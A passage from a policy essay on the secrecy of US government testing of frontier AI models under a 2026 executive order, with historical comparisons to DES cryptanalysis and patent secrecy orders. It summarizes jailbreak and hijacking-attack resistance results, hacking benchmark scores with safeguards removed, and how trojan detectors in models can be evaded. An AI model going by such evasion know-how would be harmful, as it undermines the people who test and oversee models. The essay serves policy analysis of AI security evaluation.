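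President Trump largely settled the matter in the spy agencies' favor on June 2. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), confirms that this was Executive Order 14409. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a process that would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
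2. The government measures the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model qualifies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and other officials.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

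The order rules out any mandatory license for releasing a model. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI or contain any instruction to stop publishing test results.

The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In a later letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) interprets this as giving the NSA's director the power to decide when to share them. The original text clearly lets the director decide which models qualify, but it does not specify who decides what to share. In either case, civilian researchers have no right to see an assessment, and a developer might not learn how its own model scored.

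Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the scheme was only partly voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). He has a point, because the order doesn't stop the NSA from assessing a model without a request from its developer, and the developer can't contest a benchmark it isn't allowed to see. But the label has little direct legal effect, since the order imposes no duty on a developer that declines to cooperate.

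David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was more concerned about delay. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days of access, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony. Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" that would let companies comply without postponing releases. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI.

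Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to the Treasury and Energy secretaries, among others, but not to the Commerce Secretary. The omission is weaker evidence of a demotion than it may look, because the memorandum mainly concerns agencies that use AI for defense and intelligence. However, according to the Congressional Research Service, it also directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with industry on securing advanced AI, possibly through joint testing and research. Some of that work is close to what CAISI was already doing.

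### The reported instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal made the halt public on June 9 in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the agencies implemented the executive order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. White House officials had also told it to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

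The sources described a struggle inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in model testing. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order assigned CAISI's work to a new group. CAISI was in a poor position to defend itself. In April, the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started.

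The administration did not publicly explain the halt. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the newspaper that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was protecting the public while promoting innovation. She neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The only reported reason came from the unnamed sources, who said the agencies needed time to implement the order.

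There are some plausible security reasons for a pause. If CAISI published hacking scores while the NSA labeled models against a secret threshold, outsiders could estimate the threshold by comparing the scores with the labels. Foreign intelligence services could also use public scores for unreleased models to work out which company's weights were most worth stealing. Both concerns are much weaker for models that anyone can already download.

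Some in industry and in Trump's party objected. OpenAI asked the administration to preserve CAISI and give it more resources and responsibilities. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26. He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow officials to withhold results for security reasons.

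### A public report in July

CAISI's next report examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released on June 16. The cover of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, but the report gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so CAISI must have finished it at least nine days after the cover date.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The testers compared it with several American models, including Mythos Preview.

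| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: solving difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

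For these tests, CAISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. A report nominally about a Chinese model therefore contains official hacking scores for a model that Anthropic had kept from the public.

During the June dispute over American policy on foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, security experts argued that the Mythos models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. The scores partly support that argument, at least for Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. The publicly available GPT-5.5 scored at least as well as Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles, with a gap small enough to be chance, but Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on ExploitBench.

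CAISI combined many tests into one figure using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task together with the ability of each model. On its scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

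GLM-5.2 did worse in CAISI's private tests than Z.ai's own account suggested. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software benchmark that CAISI built itself, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai couldn't have trained its model on the benchmark's questions, and TrojAI's sequestered data has the same advantage. But outsiders can't inspect the questions either.

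The safety results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where the prompts did not state a criminal purpose. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models against automated attacks that adapted to each model, but less well than the closed American models.

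CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it tested the safeguards of the American models as customers receive them, including filters. This is a fair comparison for a company that plans to download GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's online service might behave differently. CAISI acknowledges this limit and describes its settings in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the public parts of the test.

The GLM-5.2 report makes it unclear exactly what officials had halted. They may have lifted a temporary pause or made an exception for Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate publicly. The second explanation fits the following months better, because CAISI does not appear to have published another assessment of a particular model by the end of November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that month that the center had stopped publishing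 its research. The story does not account for the GLM-5.2 report but may describe the period after it fairly well.

### New tests and guidance

NIST continued to publish material on how to test models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If "exclusive" means that developers can't see the data in advance, the platform would guard against tuning to the test, which also worried TrojAI's organizers.

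By October, the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. Later that month, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center. The benchmark has 600 questions about procedures that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

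Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such pattern. The company is keeping the questions private.

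On November 24, the center asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a deadline of February 22. Guidance like this could help civilian researchers run better tests, but they can't learn from it what the center found when it tested an unreleased American model with the safeguards removed. Few of them will ever have access to such a model.

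Meanwhile, the center was losing some of its independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The director who took over after April's dismissal had also resigned, and the head of NIST was filling in. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

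Some people outside the government thought this might bring more influence and money to the center, which receives only $10 million a year. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter favors secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. None of the critics cited a finding that officials had altered, but it would be very hard for an outsider to notice an alteration if the center publishes no findings on American models.

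### The NSA's role

The NSA's part in the new system is less clear. The agencies had until August 1 to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, he did not name the companies in the talks or disclose whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. His remarks did not show that the program was fully operating.

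One known limit is that the program excludes open-weight models. The White House told developers this in August, the same day Cairncross called open-source AI vital and discussed promoting American versions around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is odd for a security program because testing before release matters more for open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. CAISI's public reports on Chinese models fill part of the gap, though only after release.

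Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was also using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that hopes to use a model against foreign networks has a reason to keep its best abilities secret, but the companies and hospitals that attackers might target with a similar model would want to know about them.

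The executive order provides one route for sharing findings. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry, to find software flaws and distribute patches. A hospital could receive a patch without knowing that an AI model had found the flaw. But the clearinghouse deals with weaknesses in ordinary software, and the order does not assign it to report how models behave.

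### The British institute

Britain's counterpart to CAISI, the AI Security Institute, published results on both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 while working close to the intelligence services. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the institute. A government tester can evidently have contact with spy agencies and still publish results on closed American models.

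The institute also publishes testing software that CAISI uses. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran a science benchmark with a version from the institute's public Inspect collection and rebuilt ExploitBench to run on Inspect. American officials can therefore check their work against British tools that any university can use.

Money may explain some of the difference, since writing a public report takes staff time and the Associated Press estimates that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's. The British institute also doesn't have to protect a threshold that the NSA has classified. But budget and staffing can't fully explain why CAISI published 21 pages on GLM-5.2 and nothing comparable on a new American model.

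### Mythos and the classified systems

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Mythos, a frontier model, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. The claim came with almost no evidence that outsiders could examine.

Later that month, an unnamed US official gave AP a narrower account. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, the company's effort to help other organizations secure critical software. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

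Breaking into a system is very different from listing its possible weaknesses. Security teams routinely find flaws that turn out to be hard to exploit, for instance because another barrier blocks the attacker. Warner was repeating what he said Rudd had told others, and he may have simplified it. The official may equally have played down an embarrassing result. Outsiders have no report, score or test description to show which account is more accurate.

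Neither Warner nor the official explained whether Mythos found the flaws from outside, with little human help, or whether government engineers first gave it the source code and network plans. If it worked from outside, a bank's head of security should worry about anyone who obtains a similar model. If it had the code and plans, the test mainly shows that Mythos could help the bank's own staff find flaws faster. Warner and the official also did not disclose how many flaws the model found, how serious they were, or whether human experts had previously missed them.

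Officials were right to withhold the flaws. Vulnerabilities in national security systems fall within a category that the classification rules protect, and a list of them would help an enemy. The general conditions of the test are much less sensitive. CAISI described those of ExploitBench in one paragraph. The model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. A similar paragraph about the classified test, without the names of any systems, would have given the bank most of the information it needed.

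### Proposals for outside checks

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a plan to improve the executive order. Liu criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MITRE's and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

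These centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They are less independent of the government. Some of the agencies that designed the benchmark already work with the centers, and a center might hesitate to tell a long-standing client that its test is poor. The plan would probably make the classified decisions more accurate, but by itself it would not let the public see them.

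Under Liu's second proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that receive early access to powerful models. The order sets no such criteria, so a rural hospital or a small utility can't know whether it might qualify. Early access can give an organization time to fix its software before attackers have the same model, so fair rules for choosing partners would be useful even if the benchmark stayed secret.

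The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because CAISI and NNSA also test models. But those agencies seldom publish their results on American models, so the public depends heavily on what the companies disclose.

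Budd's request would probably help civilian researchers more than either of Liu's proposals, and it needs no new institution. CAISI already has the models, the benchmarks and a report format that separates public tests from private ones. After an American model is released, CAISI could publish a report on it like the one on GLM-5.2, if the developer agreed and the White House allowed it.

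## What secrecy protected and cost in cryptography and patents

It is too early to tell what officials protect by withholding results from SABER or the NSA's tests of frontier models, or what other people lose. Two older cases are easier to judge because the secrets came out. In one, IBM and the NSA kept a code-breaking method secret for about 16 years. In the other, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep thousands of inventions secret during the Second World War, then released nearly all of them at once.

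### A code-breaking method known to IBM and the NSA

In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could copy the message that authorized a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty. The government adopted IBM's design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. It published the whole algorithm but not the reasons behind it. One of the designers explained those reasons 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994).

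DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits, using a secret key of 56 bits. It repeats one operation 16 times. Each round mixes part of the key into half of the block, then replaces small groups of bits by looking them up in eight fixed tables. Differential cryptanalysis exploits patterns in such tables:

1. The attacker gets a machine that holds the key to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits.
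2. The machine mixes the same key into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. In symbols, (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, where a and b are the two inputs, k is the key, and ⊕ marks the positions where two strings of bits differ. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters each table in the first round without knowing the key.
3. The tables don't treat all differences evenly. In the first DES table, one input difference leads to the same output difference for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. A perfectly even table would give two.
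4. The attacker predicts a likely chain of differences through the rounds. If the two encrypted messages differ as predicted, the attacker can work out some bits of the key, and eventually the rest.

IBM's team knew of this attack by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. They chose tables in which no input difference gives the same output difference for more than eight of the 32 possible input pairs. The attacker's prediction therefore has at most about a one-in-four chance of staying correct through each table. Other design rules forced any such prediction to pass through many tables, and after ten of them the chance that it is still correct is at most about one in a million.

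Academics published differential cryptanalysis around 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their best attack on the full 16 rounds needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the target's own machine, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

### Who gained from the silence

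DES protected banks and other users against an attack they had never heard of. The NSA also gained from the secrecy. Coppersmith explains that IBM withheld its design reasons after discussions with the agency, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and so would have weakened the American lead in cryptography. He gives no example of a foreign message that the NSA read with this technique, so his account doesn't show how much the agency gained.

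People who designed or used other ciphers remained exposed. FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, fell to attacks of this kind in 1988 and 1990. Its designers could hardly have tested for a weakness that nobody had described in public. If another country's code-breakers had found the method independently, they could have used it on any vulnerable cipher, including those American companies relied on.

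The silence also damaged trust in the government. Many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the tables. Coppersmith wrote partly to refute this, and as one of the designers he had an interest in doing so. But the evidence supports him. The tables were public, and when academics were eventually able to test them, they found that the tables resisted the attack much better than randomly chosen ones would have.

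The critics were right about the key, however. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), some of the NSA's suggested changes appear to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, but the short key clearly weakened it. Declassified documents show that the NSA asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reported in Stanford Magazine. That made trying every key 256 times easier than with 64 bits. In 1979 Admiral Inman, then the NSA's director, called the charge that the NSA had weakened DES "totally false". He later acknowledged that the agency had wanted a cipher that would stop business competitors but not a determined government.

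Anyone could see that the key was short and object to it, but the purpose of the tables was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA had strengthened or sabotaged them. People who rely on Anthropic's nuclear classifier, or another filter built from secret advice, are in a similar position.

### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

The NSA found academic research harder to control. In 1977, one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at a coming symposium might violate arms export law. He gave only his home address, and Inman denied that the agency was behind the letter. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers for them, because the university's lawyer thought a court case would be harder on a young PhD student than on a tenured professor. In 1978, the patent office ordered George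 Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It withdrew the order after protests.

A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel then worked out a compromise. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the arrangement. Authors would send their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, with three members chosen by the president's science adviser. Both participation and compliance were voluntary.

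Davida, a member of the study group, voted against the plan because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. A National Science Foundation advisory committee also opposed the plan, calling it a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's job of supporting basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. This suggests that dangerous papers were rare even by the agency's standards, although authors who expected trouble could have chosen not to submit theirs. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get past it, since the journals were reviewing the same papers at the same time.

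Sources disagree about how the review ended. Pierce was already calling it a failure in 1984, in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that it was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for few changes, and that research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used it for a decade before it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Perhaps authors gradually stopped sending papers and nobody formally ended it.

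Inman also said that the open research had done less damage than he feared, because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. By 2014 he was more worried about weak private encryption, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. He said that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government. He was looking back over more than 30 years, but as a former NSA director he had little reason to exaggerate this point.

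The NSA also failed to predict which research would matter. It approved a National Science Foundation grant to Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, a cipher that later secured most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". If its reviewers had spotted it, they might have tried to block work that American companies came to depend on. DARPA's managers face the same difficulty when they decide, before the research begins, which projects may publish freely.

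A similar review would be much harder to run for AI. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA knew the subject as well as they did.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

Unlike the cryptography cases, patents allow a rough measurement of secrecy's effect on later research, because each new patent cites the earlier inventions closest to it. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied a July 1940 law that let the patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 wartime applications and a much larger share in fields such as radar and cryptography. On November 30, 1945, it lifted nearly all the remaining orders, except those on atomic research.

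Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so he couldn't simply compare these patents with ordinary ones. But the secrecy orders ended together, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 could stay secret for only a few months. He compared the formerly secret patents from each year with other patents in the same field and year, then checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. As a further check, he looked at 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

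The patent secrecy orders seem to have kept technical information out of print. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. But the military was also censoring its own research, so the patent orders may not be the only cause. Gross also could not tell from printed words what foreign spies had learned.

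**Later invention.** Among firms and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-up work but did not prevent it permanently. Gross found no such gap among contractors, perhaps partly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers.

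Firms also moved away from the affected fields. A firm was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in a field in the late 1940s for every additional ten percentage points of its wartime applications in that field that were made secret. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents.

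**Commercial use.** Gross searched Du Pont's product catalogs for 572 new chemical terms. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The catalogs cover only one company, and competitors may have sold substitutes.

Despite these losses, the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war. Gross therefore couldn't establish whether secrecy reduced invention in the country as a whole.

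### Orders from the 1980s and 1990s

Secrecy orders continued in peacetime under a 1951 law, so their effects can also be studied outside the unusual conditions of a world war. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) starts with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under such orders. Because nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, the study examines the older patents that each secret invention built on. It matches these with other older patents from the same field and year that had received the same number of citations up to that point. The only known difference between the matched patents was that the next invention to build on one of them had become secret.

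Lines of research under secrecy orders produced about 40% fewer follow-up inventions while the orders were in force, which was four years on average. The shortfall continued after the orders ended and also appeared among firms outside the defense industry. This estimate is much larger than Gross's, partly because it compares secrecy with openness rather than long secrecy with short. Matching can't rule out every other explanation, since officials may have chosen lines of research that were about to change in ways the patent records don't show. But two studies of different periods, using different methods, both found that secrecy reduced later work.

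Patents differ from findings about AI models because a secrecy order also delayed the inventor's right to profit from the invention, which is usually not a concern for a researcher with an unpublished paper. The patent results are most relevant to new methods, such as a better way to detect trojans, because other researchers would build on those.

### Does publishing a weakness help attackers more than defenders?

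The argument for withholding a weakness has four premises:

1. Attackers don't know about it and are unlikely to find it soon.
2. Attackers who read about it could use it.
3. Defenders couldn't do much with the same information.
4. Even if someone developed a fix, it would reach most users slowly.

If all four are true, publication will probably do more harm than good. People who favor publication usually reply that attackers will find the weakness anyway, and that defenders can't fix what they haven't heard of. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that this reply is often right for software flaws, because the flaws are fairly easy to find and programmers can often write a patch within weeks that many computers install automatically. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume that the same conditions hold in AI.

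Whether the first premise holds depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to discover a weakness without help, but most criminals can't. Publication most helps attackers in between, who are skilled enough to use the idea but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could use it. They suggest asking what rule one would want the whole field to follow. Still, secrecy achieves little once the information is available elsewhere. A court once blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources, and the ban ended after a newspaper printed similar information.

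Even defensive research can help attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" presents Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for its output. Discarding the articles the detector could recognize left ones that were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

The third and fourth premises vary most between fields. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners had no simple remedy and would have had to replace their locks one building at a time. Misuse of AI can be even harder to fix when it exploits ordinary habits. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognizing each other by voice. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant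 fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

That conclusion applies less directly to AI assurance, because the voice fraud exploited a human habit, whereas a trojan is a fault in a model, which its owner can retrain or replace. But TrojAI's teams found that models are harder to repair than ordinary software. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately leave out the wider benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so the losses measured in the patent studies would be another reason to publish.

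### The test applied to three findings

| Finding | Would attackers find it anyway? | Could defenders act on it? | How fast would a fix spread? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A public trojan detector misses a class of triggers | Probably, by testing their own trojans against it | Yes, by no longer trusting a clean result | The warning quickly, a better detector slowly |
| A drone already in service has an unpatched weakness | Less likely, unless they obtain a drone or its model | Only the owner and its suppliers | Slowly, through retraining, new tests and updates to each drone |
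| A general method gives a better test of robustness | Perhaps, but it would help them less | Yes, any developer could test its own models | Quickly, if the code is public |

The case for publishing the detector's failure is strong, because a warning is useful even before anyone has a remedy. A company can run a second detector or delay a release once it knows the first is unreliable. Some attackers would learn which triggers to use, but a capable attacker who can download the detector can find that out in private. That changes if the detector is secret and only one agency uses it, because attackers can't test against it and few outsiders rely on it.

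For the drone, all four premises are plausible, and officials should withhold details of the weakness at least until the owner has fixed it. DARPA may have restricted SABER partly because results could reveal how military systems perform, and that reason fits this case well. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who observed that armies don't publish the location of their land mines because outsiders could teach them little about where to put the mines. But if the drone's software came from a public model also used in delivery robots, the robots' makers need a warning too.

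A general evaluation method should normally be public. Evaluators can still keep the test data secret, as NIST did in TrojAI.

### Delayed and limited disclosure

Officials and researchers often have options between full publication and silence. People who find software flaws usually tell the vendor first and the public later, often after about a month. This works well when one company can fix the problem, but if a weakness affects a whole type of model, researchers may have to warn dozens of developers, and users remain exposed without knowing it in the meantime.

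Delaying publication also helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that an attacker could have done so.

Delays also tend to grow unless someone sets a deadline. An official who worked on the wartime patent orders wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave them in force. The National Science Foundation did better in 1980, when it gave a grant to Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors. He had to hold back any result that might need classification while the government reviewed it, but for no more than 60 days. DARPA's current instructions set no time limit for its reviewers.

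Researchers can also publish only part of their work, such as a paper without its code. This makes the work less useful to unskilled attackers, but also to small companies that want to check their own models. Skilled attackers can often rebuild the code from the paper, so leaving it out may hinder defenders more than it hinders the most dangerous attackers.

Limited disclosure gives the full result to a chosen group. Gross found that wartime contractors' inventions showed no loss of later citations, which is encouraging, although contractors differed from other firms in many ways besides their permission to share. But officials would have to choose the group, and they know their own contractors best, so they would probably leave out a university laboratory or small company with no defense contract. In Gross's study, secrecy hurt small firms and firms without contracts most.
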